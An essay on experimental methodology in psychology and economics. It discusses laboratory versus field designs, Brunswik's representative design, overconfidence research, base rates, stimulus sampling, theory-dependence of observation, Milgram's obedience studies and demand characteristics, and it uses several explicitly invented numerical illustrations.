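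List distinguishes four experimental designs by who takes part, in what environment, and whether they know about the study. Two of them fall between the laboratory experiment and the natural field experiment. The artefactual field experiment typically brings a laboratory task to people from the population of interest, while the framed field experiment gives such people a realistic task or product. He argues from a model of rational choice that each design measures something the others cannot, so economists should not treat different results as rival measurements of one quantity.

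List's example is a laboratory version of the Dictator Game in which giving becomes cheaper for the participant. Suppose the experimenter finds an elasticity of 2.5, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the price of giving raises gifts by about 2.5 per cent. List thinks this figure is informative about something, but possibly not about the effect of a government tax break for charitable gifts. A natural field experiment would come closer to measuring that effect. In the laboratory, though, experimenters can create the conditions a theory assumes and enforce the requirements for identifying a cause. Field researchers must instead show that the market happens to satisfy most of these requirements.

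Artificial settings also differ from one another. List cites a 2023 study in which Huber and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of people to different research designs, all meant to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation in results between designs was about 1.6 times the average sampling error. Comparing "the laboratory" with "the field" ignores this variation.

List's approach is useful for practical questions because it requires economists to say which quantity they need before they choose a method. But economists could also use it to excuse any failed replication. If a failure always means only that the second study measured a different quantity, no result can contradict another. List says that his model makes such differences predictable, but this prevents the excuse only if economists use the model before the second study to predict how the result will change.

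### Bias in experiments and disparities in the world

The difference between carrying over a finding and carrying over a theory matters a great deal in research on discrimination. In many experiments, participants judge people who differ only in race or sex, so any difference in judgement is evidence of bias. Psychologists have used such results to explain why some groups fare worse than others in schools, hiring and encounters with the police. The social psychologist Joseph Cesario argued in a 2022 article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that the results cannot support these explanations without much more evidence.

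In *Reply to the commentaries*, Cesario (2022) restates the argument as four questions. Do laboratory tasks represent the situations in which people make real decisions? Do participants have the same goals and expertise as those decision-makers? Are researchers neglecting other forces that affect how groups fare? And do the conditions that produce bias in an experiment exist outside it?

Some invented figures show how much the answers could matter. Suppose managers in an experiment read applications from equally qualified people with middling records, and invite 60 per cent of one group to interview but only 40 per cent of another. The gap is 20 percentage points. In the real firm, only 10 per cent of applicants in each group have middling records, and managers easily accept or reject the rest on their merits. The same bias would then produce a gap of

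0.10 × 20 = 2 percentage points.

If the groups also differ in how many members apply or in their access to schooling, most of the disparity in who works at the firm may have causes other than bias. The experiment would still have shown that bias can occur, which is the first of Mook's uses for an artificial setting, but not how much of the disparity bias explains.

Some of the 29 commentaries the journal published defended experiments as one useful method among many, or as useful models despite real concerns about external validity. Cesario can accept this, because he asks what else psychologists need to know before they apply the results. Freeman, Johnson and Stroessner argued that accuracy in social judgement does not exclude bias. A manager whose judgements are mostly right may still treat two equally good applicants differently. An experiment with matched applications can reveal this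 directly, whereas in a firm's own records, applicants from different groups usually differ in other ways too. This is a strong reason to keep the experiments, though the size of the effect outside them remains unknown.

The most serious challenge came from Jasperse, Stillerman and Amodio, who argued that the context missing from experiments makes racial bias worse in the real world instead of cancelling it. One way this could happen is by repetition. Suppose a career has five stages, and 80 per cent of one group pass each stage but only 76 per cent of another. The proportions who pass all five are

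0.80⁵ = 0.33 and 0.76⁵ = 0.25.

A gap of 4 points at each stage leaves the second group with almost a quarter fewer successes than the first. An experiment on a single stage would have underestimated this disparity, and one on only average applicants would have overestimated it.

Cesario replied that most of the commentators who defended experimental social psychology had not directly addressed his main arguments. The possibility of amplification addresses one of them, because it concerns features of real decisions that experiments leave out. It challenges his conclusion, but it equally supports his demand for evidence about those decisions. An experiment with matched applications cannot measure how many real applicants are borderline or how many biased decisions each will face. To find out, researchers have to sample the decisions that managers, teachers and police officers actually make.

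## The case for sampling real situations

Psychologists who study how students behave test many students, because any one student may be unusual. But they often draw general conclusions from only a few situations, which they made up themselves. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, called this a double standard. His remedy, representative design, requires psychologists to sample situations as carefully as they sample people.

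Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, say researchers can either draw situations at random from the environment or construct situations that preserve its properties. Brunswik used real situations in a 1944 study of how people perceive size. As Hoffrage and Hertwig recount, he arranged for a woman to be interrupted during her daily life and asked what was most conspicuous to her at that moment. He conceded that the sample might not represent life perfectly, but thought it was more varied than any laboratory design could be.

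Random sampling requires a defined population, and it is not obvious that sizes have one, since a mountain, a fingernail and the gap between two chairs can all be measured. Brunswik answered that people attend to certain sizes because they might handle an object or walk around it, and that these sizes form a much narrower class with a typical value and a limited spread. He therefore defined the population by what matters to the person, although he still measured each object with a ruler.

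### What a factorial design breaks

In a factorial design, an experimenter varies several features and combines every level of each with every level of the others. Brunswik considered this an improvement on changing one feature at a time, but denied that it made an experiment representative. People may rarely meet the resulting combinations, and crossing the features removes any correlation between them.

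An invented example shows what can go wrong. An estate agent uses the size of a house's garden to guess from the road whether the house is large or small inside. The table compares 100 houses in her town with 100 pictures from a factorial experiment.

| | Houses in the town | Pictures in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Large house, large garden | 40 | 25 |
| Large house, small garden | 10 | 25 |
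| Small house, large garden | 10 | 25 |
| Small house, small garden | 40 | 25 |
| Correlation between house and garden | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent's correct guesses | 80 | 50 |

In the experiment, the agent does no better than chance. She is using the same sensible method as before, which fails only because the experimenter has removed the correlation it depends on. A psychologist who concluded from this that estate agents cannot judge houses would be wrong about agents working in the town.

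The factorial experiment would still be the better way to find out which cue the agent uses. In the town, an agent who looked at gardens and one who counted windows would probably make similar guesses, since large houses tend to have more of both. Only houses with unusual combinations of garden and windows would distinguish the two agents. Waugh and Norman similarly separated the passage of time from the number of later digits. Psychologists therefore have good reason to break a correlation when they want to identify the cue or cause responsible, but to keep it when they want to know how well people manage.

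Brunswik admitted that full representative design would require research projects on a scale unheard of in experimental psychology, and he expected mixtures of the two methods to become more common. Hogarth (2005) likewise says in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* that representative design sets a high methodological standard.

### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

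The strongest evidence for Brunswik's method comes from research on general knowledge. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and then state their confidence in their choice, from 50 per cent for a guess to 100 per cent for certainty. If their average confidence exceeds the percentage they get right, they are overconfident. By 1991, psychologists had found overconfidence many times, and neither warnings nor rewards had done much to reduce it. Many attributed it to a bias in thinking. One proposal was that people search their memories mainly for reasons that support the answer they have picked.

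Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, suggested instead that people judge their knowledge well and that experimenters had been asking misleading questions. In their theory, someone asked which of two German cities has more inhabitants first tries to remember the populations. If that fails, she looks for a cue that distinguishes the cities, such as whether each has a team in the top football league. She chooses the city the cue favours, and her confidence equals how often she has found the cue to be right. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the football cue was right for 91 per cent of the pairs in which only one city had a team.

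Suppose a quiz writer starts with 100 such pairs. The cue gives the right answer for 91 of them and the wrong answer for nine. To make the quiz hard, the writer keeps all nine exceptions and only nine of the others. Someone who relies on the cue will answer half the questions correctly but still be 91 per cent confident, because she can't tell from the questions how the writer chose them. Real quizzes contain such exceptions too. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong.

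Both theories predict overconfidence in an ordinary quiz, but they make different predictions for questions drawn at random from an environment that people know. If people look mainly for reasons that support their answers, they should be overconfident on these questions too. If they have instead learned how reliable their cues are, their confidence should match their accuracy.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 300 questions, one for each possible pair. They took another 50 questions from an earlier general-knowledge study. Eighty students at the University of Konstanz answered all 350.

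| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence | Correct when "100% confident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points | 72.4% |
| Randomly sampled city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points | 90.8% |

Average confidence differed by only about four points between the selected and the randomly sampled questions, while accuracy differed by nearly nineteen. Peter Juslin made the same comparison in a study published in 1994. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, report that the first studies with random samples, including the 1994 study, found almost no overconfidence when people answered 70 to 80 per cent of the questions correctly.

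This is difficult to reconcile with Chow's view that representativeness is irrelevant to testing theories. Another quiz of the usual kind would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, since both theories predicted overconfidence there. The random sample discriminated between them because it was representative. Chow could answer that the phenomenon was overconfidence in quizzes, and that the random questions were useful because they differed from the usual quiz. This is partly right, and the students were not doing anything lifelike when they ticked boxes about 300 pairs of cities. But an arbitrary difference from the usual quiz would not have helped, because one theory was about how well people's confidence fits their environment, and testing it requires a fair sample of that environment.

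### A prediction about counting

Gigerenzer and colleagues also made a riskier prediction. After every 50 questions, they asked the students how many they had answered correctly, and they expected the students to base this estimate on their experience of quizzes rather than of cities. They compare this to a wine expert whose friend likes to test him with unusual bottles. The expert may be fairly sure of each guess, because he goes by the taste, yet expect to get many wrong, because he knows his friend. If the friend secretly starts choosing bottles at random, the expert will do better than he expects.

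The students behaved like the expert. In the selected quiz, they were overconfident about individual answers but underestimated their total score by about one answer in 50. With the random city pairs, where their confidence in each answer was accurate, they underestimated their total by about nine in 50. A general tendency to overrate one's own knowledge would not produce this pattern.

### How much overconfidence remains

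Griffin and Tversky objected in 1992 that the selected questions were also much harder. Psychologists knew that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so difficulty alone might explain the result. Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked 50 of the random city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and found the same overconfidence on both. This showed that the subject matter was not responsible, but it did not answer Griffin and Tversky, who would have expected that result from questions of equal difficulty.

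Juslin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of how questions were selected from the effect of how hard they were. They collected results from 95 groups of people who had answered selected questions and 35 groups who had answered representative samples. Average confidence was 73 per cent for both kinds of question. Accuracy was 64 per cent on the selected questions and 72 per cent on the representative ones, so people were overconfident by 9 points and 1 point respectively. When the comparison was limited to hard sets with the same accuracy, 65 per cent, overconfidence was 10 points for the selected questions and 5 for the representative ones.

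Difficulty therefore does not explain the whole difference, but selection does not eliminate overconfidence on hard questions either. Juslin and colleagues attribute much of the remaining overconfidence to the response scale. Someone who is guessing cannot report less than 50 per cent confidence, so any error in using the scale can only push the answer up. Their calculations imply that this effect would produce about 3 points of overconfidence at 65 per cent accuracy, even without any bias in thinking.

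Their review has weaknesses. They were defending a theory they had helped to develop, and about half of the representative samples came from their own laboratory. Sieck (2007) agrees with Griffin and Tversky that question selection cannot be a complete explanation. When Gigerenzer and colleagues repeated their experiment with 97 new students and another random sample of cities, they themselves found overconfidence of about 2 to 4 points, depending on the response scale, compared with 14 to 16 points for the selected questions.

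Quiz writers probably produced most of the overconfidence in these experiments, though perhaps not all of it. This conclusion applies only to confidence in answers to questions of this kind. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's performance, thinking oneself better than others, and being too certain that an estimate is accurate. Experiments with random pairs of cities don't test whether most drivers think they drive better than average.

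Misleading questions are still useful for finding out how people arrive at their confidence. Koriat (2018) found that people base their confidence on a simple rule fitted to their natural environment. They use the same rule on questions that most people get wrong, where higher confidence is a sign of a wrong answer. Misleading questions reveal what the rule is by showing where it fails, while a random sample with few such questions would show mainly that the rule works.

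### Koehler and Dawes on base rates

Psychologists had a similar argument in 1996 about base rates, the overall frequencies of things in a population. In a well-known problem devised by Kahneman and Tversky, a cab causes an accident at night. In the city, 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness who identifies the colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that the cab was blue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is right is

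(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.41.

Many people answer 80 per cent, as if the number of green cabs made no difference.

In a review in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Jonathan Koehler argued that psychologists had oversold the "base rate fallacy". People in the experiments usually gave base rates some weight, and the amount depended on the task. Outside the laboratory, base rates are often ambiguous, unreliable or out of date, and a doctor who gives little weight to an old figure from another hospital may be acting sensibly. Koehler therefore called for more ecologically valid research, in rich and realistic settings.

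Robyn Dawes replied in a commentary that Koehler had mistaken the purpose of experiments, which is to choose between explanations of past observations, not to estimate how common an effect is. Dawes thought external validity came from reproducing an effect in the laboratory with as little contamination as possible, including from real-world factors, rather than from sampling problems that represent everyday decisions.

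Dawes is right about questions such as why people answer 80 per cent. They may be unable to combine the two figures, or they may think the number of green cabs is irrelevant to this accident. In another version of the problem, the two companies have the same number of cabs, but green cabs cause 85 per cent of the accidents. The arithmetic is the same, yet people give the base rate more weight, apparently because they now infer that green cabs have careless drivers. This counts against the first explanation, and we can conclude that without knowing how often witnesses identify cabs at night.

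Koehler is right that cab problems, however many are run, cannot show how often people neglect base rates in their work or how much harm it does, just as the factorial pictures of houses could not show how well the estate agent does in her town. Chase (1998), in *Visions of rationality*, makes a similar comparison with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Vision scientists do not conclude from the illusion that people are generally bad at judging length, but many psychologists who studied errors of judgement did conclude from laboratory problems that human judgement in general was badly flawed. If, as Dawes says, experiments are not meant to estimate how common an effect is, that conclusion was unjustified.

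His claim about external validity is weaker. A clean demonstration in the laboratory makes it easier to tell what caused an effect, but it doesn't show that the effect occurs elsewhere. The overconfidence research also shows that the two purposes are not always separate, because psychologists had to sample an environment to choose between explanations.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) thought that both sides of the debate about whether people reason by Bayes' rule had focused on mental processes and neglected the format in which people receive information. The cab problem, for example, can be stated in counts. Of 100 cabs, 15 are blue, and the witness would call 12 of those blue; 85 are green, and she would call 17 of those blue. When she says a cab is blue, she is therefore right in 12 cases out of 29. Outside the laboratory, people often learn frequencies by meeting cases one at a time,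 so the form of a problem stated in percentages may be as untypical as the content of a misleading quiz question.

### One video and thousands of participants

Tal Yarkoni extended Brunswik's complaint to the statistics of ordinary experiments in "The generalizability crisis" (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2022). Psychologists usually allow for the chance that they tested unusual people, but often don't allow for the chance that they used unusual stimuli. They then state their conclusions as if they had sampled stimuli as well as people.

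One of Yarkoni's examples is verbal overshadowing, the finding that people who describe a face become worse at recognizing it. In the original experiment, published in 1990, participants watched a video of a bank robbery. Dozens of laboratories later repeated the study together using the same video, so they measured the effect for that video very precisely but learned almost nothing about how it varies between faces or crimes.

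A simplified formula shows why adding participants cannot help. Suppose researchers test n people and use m videos. If the true effect varies between videos with standard deviation s, and scores vary between people with standard deviation p, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

√(s²/m + p²/n).

Take s as 0.10 and p as 0.50, both invented. The table gives the standard error with and without the term for videos.

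| Videos | People | Ignoring variation between videos | Including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.054 |

With one video, the true uncertainty about videos in general cannot fall below 0.10, even with a million participants. The usual calculation for 2,500 people makes the result look ten times as precise as it is. A hundred people who watched 25 videos would give a better estimate.

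Daniël Lakens, Duygu Uygun Tunç and Mehmet Necip Tunç replied that there is no generalizability crisis. They argued that nobody can draw a random sample of the ways to test a psychological concept, because nobody can list them all. They also thought psychologists already have good ways to judge how general a theory is, such as trying to falsify it in new conditions.

This reply is strong when a psychologist is testing a theory meant to hold everywhere, because a single video in which the predicted effect fails to appear can count against such a theory. It is weaker when psychologists report an average effect and apply it to eyewitnesses in general, because an average has to be taken over some population. Researchers can sometimes define that population, as Gigerenzer and colleagues did with 65 cities. When they cannot, they can still use more than one video, or vary the features that seem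 most likely to matter, as Almaatouq and colleagues propose.

### The 2025 case for naturalistic tasks

Carvalho and Lampinen (2025), in *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science*, cite Yarkoni's article among the reasons to doubt how far theories in their field generalize. They work on computational models of thinking, and they want researchers to test each model first on simple tasks and then on increasingly natural ones. For example, a model that predicts how people classify drawings of isolated objects might next be tested on how they recognize photographs, and then on how they search for objects in a virtual room. Researchers would estimate the model's parameters on one set of cases and test its predictions on others.

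Researchers can make a task more natural in their sense in two ways. They can widen the range of something they already vary, for instance by including many more everyday objects. Or they can add something that might interact with the process under study, such as speech in an experiment that had used only written sentences. How far to go depends on the theory, because a task counts as more natural if it covers more of the variation over which the theory should hold. This definition avoids the difficulty that Holleman and colleagues found with a single scale from artificial to natural.

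Carvalho and Lampinen illustrate why this matters with a study by Francis and colleagues of the trolley problem, in which a person can sacrifice one life to save several. People's moral judgements differed greatly depending on whether they read a description or faced the situation in virtual reality. A theory based only on written versions would have missed this difference. But the study does not show which version is closer to what people would do in real life. Virtual reality adds sights, sounds and time pressure, and researchers would have to vary these separately to explain the difference.

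Until recently, experimenters usually had to choose between that sort of control and natural variety. Carvalho and Lampinen think AI has made this tradeoff less severe. Researchers can now automatically generate realistic images and virtual worlds while controlling selected features, and build models that perform tasks in them. For example, they could place the same object in thousands of different rooms and vary only its distance from the viewer.

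Their method differs slightly from Brunswik's. They say researchers need not reproduce all the correlations of the natural environment, and may want combinations that never occur in it. This freedom helps researchers find out which feature affects behaviour. But a thousand generated rooms are not a sample of the rooms people live in, so a success rate measured in them would have the same fault as the estate agent's score of 50 out of 100. To estimate how often people find their keys at home, researchers would still need to know how common each kind of room is and how often people lose their keys in each place.

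## How theories shape the interpretation of events

Psychologists who sample real situations and those who invent artificial ones both assume that they can agree about what they have observed. The social psychologist Kenneth Gergen challenged this assumption in 1991, arguing that researchers' theoretical assumptions determine what they count as a fact, and that observation therefore cannot be the main standard for judging theories. If he was right, it hardly matters whether evidence comes from a laboratory or a real situation, because each side will interpret it to suit its own theory.

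Gergen started from theory-dependence, the idea that observations, or interpretations of them, depend on theoretical assumptions. Most philosophers of science accept some form of this idea, but the term covers several claims, and Gergen's is much stronger than the others.

### Hanson, Duhem and Gergen

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson argued in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958) that what people know affects what they see. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the dawn together. Tycho, who thinks the sun goes round the earth, sees the sun rise. Kepler, who thinks the earth turns, sees the horizon drop away from a stationary sun.

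The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone, but only together with auxiliary assumptions. W. V. Quine extended this to all knowledge in 1951, adding that people can keep believing any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

Gergen went further than any of them, writing in a passage that Chow quotes that nobody can falsify a theory even in principle, because the facts for and against it "are the products of theoretical presuppositions".

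This does not follow from Hanson's claim. Tycho and Kepler can agree on the minute the sun's edge clears the horizon, and either of them could have predicted the wrong minute. People need concepts to observe anything, but those concepts don't determine what they will find. Someone who climbs a tree to look for wet leaves must know what a leaf is and what counts as wet, but she may find the leaves dry even if she firmly believes it rained.

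Duhem's claim fits badly with Gergen's. Duhem's problem arises when a prediction fails and scientists don't know which of their assumptions is wrong. If a theory produced its own facts, its predictions would never fail, so this problem would not arise.

Gergen also argued that falsifying a theory requires accepting a network of assumptions that have no empirical justification. Chow answers that some of these assumptions, such as the rules of deductive logic, are not empirical and so don't need empirical justification. Others are empirical, and people can check them. Two observers who disagree about whether wind dried the leaves can consult a weather station. They must then trust the station's instruments, as Gergen could point out, but the argument is not circular, because assumptions about instruments are not assumptions about whether it rained or a crew washed the road. The observers can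 settle their disagreement once they reach something they both accept.

### What rivals can agree on

Chow's main reply separates three things that Gergen ran together. In the digit study, they are:

- What the response was. A participant says "seven", and the experimenter needs the decimal number system to record it as 7.
- Whether the response was correct. This depends on the rules of the task, which ask for the digit that followed the marked one.
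- What each theory predicts. Only this depends on the theories of interference and decay.

Someone who thinks forgetting is caused by decay and someone who thinks it is caused by interference could mark the same answer sheets and get the same totals. Chow uses "objectivity" to mean this kind of agreement, which observers can reach whichever theory they favour. The evidence can depend on other theories, as long as it is neutral between the ones being tested.

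This answers Gergen's general claim, but rival theorists may also need to agree on how to describe an experiment's conditions. They can easily count the digits in a list, but in the Petersons' counting task, a decay theorist could accept every recall score and still reject Waugh and Norman's assumption about how much each spoken number interferes.

The experiments on the visual store show another place where a theory could influence the evidence. In the version that Chow describes, a tone tells people which of three rows to report only after the items have disappeared, so researchers estimate the number of items available to them as

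average number reported from a row × number of rows.

If people report 2.5 items on average, the estimate is 7.5, compared with the four or five they can typically report when asked for all of them. Chow points out that researchers can use this measure without assuming that a visual store exists. But he says people need a hundred or more practice trials, because beginners start to process the items before they hear the tone. He thinks some researchers disagree about the store because they gave participants too little training.

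He may be right. But if researchers judged the training sufficient only when the predicted advantage appeared, they would be using the theory to select the evidence for it, much as Gergen feared. They can avoid this by fixing the amount of practice in advance or by checking people's mastery of the task independently of that advantage.

### What Milgram's participants thought they were doing

Milgram's obedience experiments are a harder test of Chow's reply, because the act that Milgram measured can be interpreted in quite different ways. In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) told 40 men from the New Haven area that he was studying the effect of punishment on learning. Each man tested a learner on word pairs and pressed a switch to shock him for every mistake, moving to the next switch each time. The 30 switches were labelled from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an accomplice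 and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and the experimenter told the men to treat silence as a wrong answer.

Twenty-six of the 40 participants in Milgram's obedience experiment continued to 450 volts. When Milgram described the experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale, they predicted on average that about one person in a hundred would go that far.

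Everyone can agree on how many men pressed the last switch, and that these men obeyed in Milgram's sense by complying with all the experimenter's commands. But Milgram wanted to explain why people harm others when ordered to, so he also needed to know whether the men thought they were harming anyone. Chow's three distinctions don't cover what participants think they are doing. A theory of destructive obedience depends on this, although it makes little difference when someone says "seven" in a digit-recall task.

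The men may have thought they were helping the learner. The cover story encouraged this belief, and the experimenter told men who hesitated that the shocks would cause no permanent tissue damage and that they must continue until the learner knew all the pairs. This explanation is less plausible for the last ten switches, because by then the learner had stopped answering and gave no sign of learning.

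Another possibility is that the men did not believe the shocks were real, but Milgram reported that nearly all of them did. When asked afterwards how painful the last few shocks had been, they gave an average rating of 13.42 on a 14-point scale. The question presupposed that the learner had received shocks, which may have discouraged the men from admitting doubts, but ratings this high are still hard to reconcile with widespread disbelief.

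*Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) questioned Milgram's account, using an unpublished analysis of 23 variations of the experiment by his assistant Taketo Murata. In 18 of the variations, participants who fully believed they were inflicting pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. If belief made no difference and each variation were equally likely to come out either way, this pattern would appear in 18 or more variations only about once in 190 times.

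Perry and colleagues infer that doubt increased obedience and that belief in the learner's pain increased defiance. But participants who had gone up to 450 volts also had a motive to say afterwards that they had never fully believed the learner was in pain.

An earlier study of 91 conversations recorded immediately after the sessions has a similar ambiguity. According to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), most obedient participants justified continuing by saying they believed the learner was not really being harmed. Some may have thought the shocks were fake, while others may have thought they were painful but trusted the experimenter's assurance that they caused no lasting damage.

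Laura Niemi, Edouard Machery and John Doris defend Milgram in the Scientific American article *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They reanalysed his data and found that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real, and that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would have been so upset if they knew the shocks were fake. Milgram had seen participants sweat, tremble and dig their fingernails into their flesh.

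The two analyses may conflict less than they seem to, because both would be consistent with a small difference in belief that was in the same direction in most variations. Such a difference would also mean that disbelief explains only a small part of the obedience.

A third group of researchers thinks participants believed the shocks were real but also believed in the research. The researchers examined comments from 659 of Milgram's roughly 800 volunteers, most of whom said they were very happy to have taken part. One of them, Alex Haslam, told Medical Xpress (2014) that the main reason participants were not distressed was that they did not think they had done anything wrong. By the time the volunteers commented, though, Milgram's staff had told them that nobody was hurt, so their happiness may partly have been relief.

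Newer evidence makes it harder to see Milgram's obedient participants as devoted assistants. According to PsyPost's *Audio tapes reveal mass rule breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (2026), David Kaposi analysed audio recordings of the sessions and found that these participants broke the rules of the learning procedure in nearly half of their actions. People who cared mainly about the science should have been more careful, although stress may have caused some of the lapses.

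The evidence suggests that most of Milgram's participants thought they were causing pain, while a substantial number had doubts or trusted the experimenter to prevent serious harm. This evidence doesn't support Gergen's claim that theories produce the facts. Researchers who disagree about Milgram use the same archive and accept some of the same tests, such as whether people who believed the shocks were real stopped sooner. They still disagree largely because participants reported their beliefs afterward, when they had reasons to make themselves look good.

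### Events that nobody arranged

Milgram could vary the situation and see how participants' behavior changed. When participants chose the voltage themselves, very few gave the maximum shock, which counts against the idea that those who obeyed simply wanted to hurt someone. When two other people in the room refused to continue, the great majority of participants refused too.

Ordinary events seldom come with comparisons like these. Suppose a clerk sends a customer a misleading letter after her manager asks her to. She may have felt she had to obey, agreed with the manager, feared for her job or thought the letter harmless. Nobody has seen what she would have done with the same letter without the manager's request, so people who try to explain her behaviour have to guess. Someone who thinks people act mainly out of obedience will guess differently from someone who thinks they act mainly out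 of self-interest. Gergen's description fits this situation much better than it fits the digit study.

Chow stresses that a comparison also removes many measurement errors. If a faulty timer adds 50 milliseconds to every response, both conditions look slower than they are, but the difference between them is correct. An observer of one event has no second measurement to subtract. Even if two branches of the clerk's company had managers who gave different orders, their staff and customers would probably differ too.

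Comparing two conditions does not remove an error that affects one more than the other. For example, the participants who saw two people refuse may have taken the refusals as a sign that the shocks were real. The refusals would then have affected their beliefs about the shocks as well as whom they were inclined to follow.

### Guessing the purpose of an experiment

Participants interpret experiments too. In 1962, the psychiatrist and psychologist Martin Orne argued that they look for cues to the researcher's hypothesis and try to behave accordingly. He called these cues demand characteristics. *In the real world people have goals and beliefs*, by the statistics blogger Jessica, similarly argues that if researchers don't explain how they will judge an answer, participants have to make up a goal. Different people may make up different goals, and researchers then cannot tell what the answers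 mean.

She recommends giving participants a clear goal and a reward for achieving it. A commenter, Fintan, objected that researchers might then exclude people who seem to ignore the goal, leaving only participants who behave as expected. Training people on the visual task until they produce the right result carries the same danger.

Chow thought the evidence for demand characteristics was poor. Supporters of the idea had observed that thirsty people kept eating salty crackers when an experimenter asked them to, and that volunteers were willing to pick up a poisonous snake. Chow replied that these observations had no comparison condition, so they were not experiments. They showed that people will do strange things on request, but not that this changes the difference between two conditions, which experimenters use to draw their conclusions.

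Some invented scores show what he meant.

| What researchers tell participants | Control condition | Treatment condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the hypothesis | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| They expect high scores | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| They expect the treatment to raise scores | 40 | 56 | 16 |

In the second row, eagerness to please raises all the scores but doesn't change the measured effect of the treatment. Only the pattern in the last row would mislead the researchers. Participants may not find it hard to produce the difference in that row, although Chow doubted that they could. Someone who watches a moving film about refugees and then answers questions about refugees can guess what the researchers hope to find without knowing what the control group watched.

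Chow made the same criticism of research on experimenters' expectations. In 1963 Rosenthal and Fode had assistants ask people to rate how successful the person in a photograph had been, on a scale from −10 to +10. Assistants who expected an average of +5 obtained higher ratings than those who expected −5. Chow objected that each assistant had collected data in only one condition. In a study published in 1994, he had each assistant run a complete experiment with two conditions, and found that their expectations did not change the difference between the conditions. This was a better test of the claim, although one negative result cannot rule out a small effect.

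Chow's claim that there is no valid evidence for demand effects is out of date. In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles and colleagues combined 252 effects from 52 studies that had deliberately varied what participants thought the researchers expected. On average, responses moved towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a shift of 0.89 towards the hypothesis to a shift of 0.46 away from it, as if participants were defying the researchers.

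His distinction between scores and differences is still useful. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known political science survey experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset the purpose of the experiment. Telling them did not change the treatment effects.

In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) measured both what participants believed about the hypothesis and what they did. In one experiment, 751 people divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Before deciding, some read that the researchers expected them to give more than they normally would, some read that the researchers expected them to give less, and the rest read neither statement.

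| Message | Thought the hypothesis was a large gift | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to give more | 57% | 35 cents |
| No message | 14% | 32 cents |
| Expected to give less | 7% | 31 cents |

The differences in giving were not statistically reliable. Two more experiments, on a moral dilemma and on attitudes to groups, gave similar results. Woodley and colleagues conclude that demand is unlikely to fully explain an effect larger than 0.20 standard deviations in studies of this kind.

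The result for the dollar is a little less reassuring than it looks. The message to give more increased the share of people who thought the hypothesis was a large gift by only 43 percentage points, and it raised giving by about 3.4 cents. If the message worked entirely by changing that belief, the people whose belief it changed gave on average

3.4 / 0.43 = 7.9 cents more,

or about 0.3 standard deviations. This estimate is very uncertain, and giving nothing extra is well within its margin of error. But it shows that a weak average effect can hide a stronger one among the participants who took the hint.

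Studies that tell participants a hypothesis may also miss the influence of subtler cues, which researchers can give without noticing. *Addressing Demand Artifacts in Psychological Research (and Beyond)* attributes most of the danger to these subtler cues and describes evidence for their effects in clinical, cognitive and social psychology.

Direct requests can be more powerful than hints. Woodley and colleagues describe research by de Quidt and colleagues in which telling people that they would do the researchers a favour by acting in a certain way changed behaviour by 0.23 to 1.06 standard deviations. Another team later found much weaker effects with the same wording. Milgram's experimenter went further and told participants that they had no choice. Compliance with the researcher contaminates the results of most experiments, but Milgram wanted to study it. It is still unresolved whether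 people comply as readily outside a laboratory, where they have less reason to assume that somebody is keeping everyone safe.

### When rivals disagree about what counts as a result

Interference and decay are theories within cognitive psychology, and their supporters agree on how to score a memory test. Chow acknowledged that disputes between frameworks are different, such as the one between cognitive psychology and psychodynamics, which explains behaviour by unconscious motives. He said that whether data could settle such a dispute depended on issues beyond the scope of his paper.

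He added in 2002 that people with an entirely different worldview could still test their own theories by the same logic. This is true, but it doesn't show how anyone could choose between worldviews.

When a guest at a party forgets someone's name, a cognitive psychologist counts how many names she forgets and usually treats it as chance that she forgot that particular one. A Freudian wants to know why she forgot that one, and may conclude that it reminded her of someone who had hurt her. The Freudian has little interest in memory tests that use lists of digits, because the digits have no personal meaning for anyone. The cognitive psychologist does not accept the guest's associations with the name as data, because there is no agreed way to score them.

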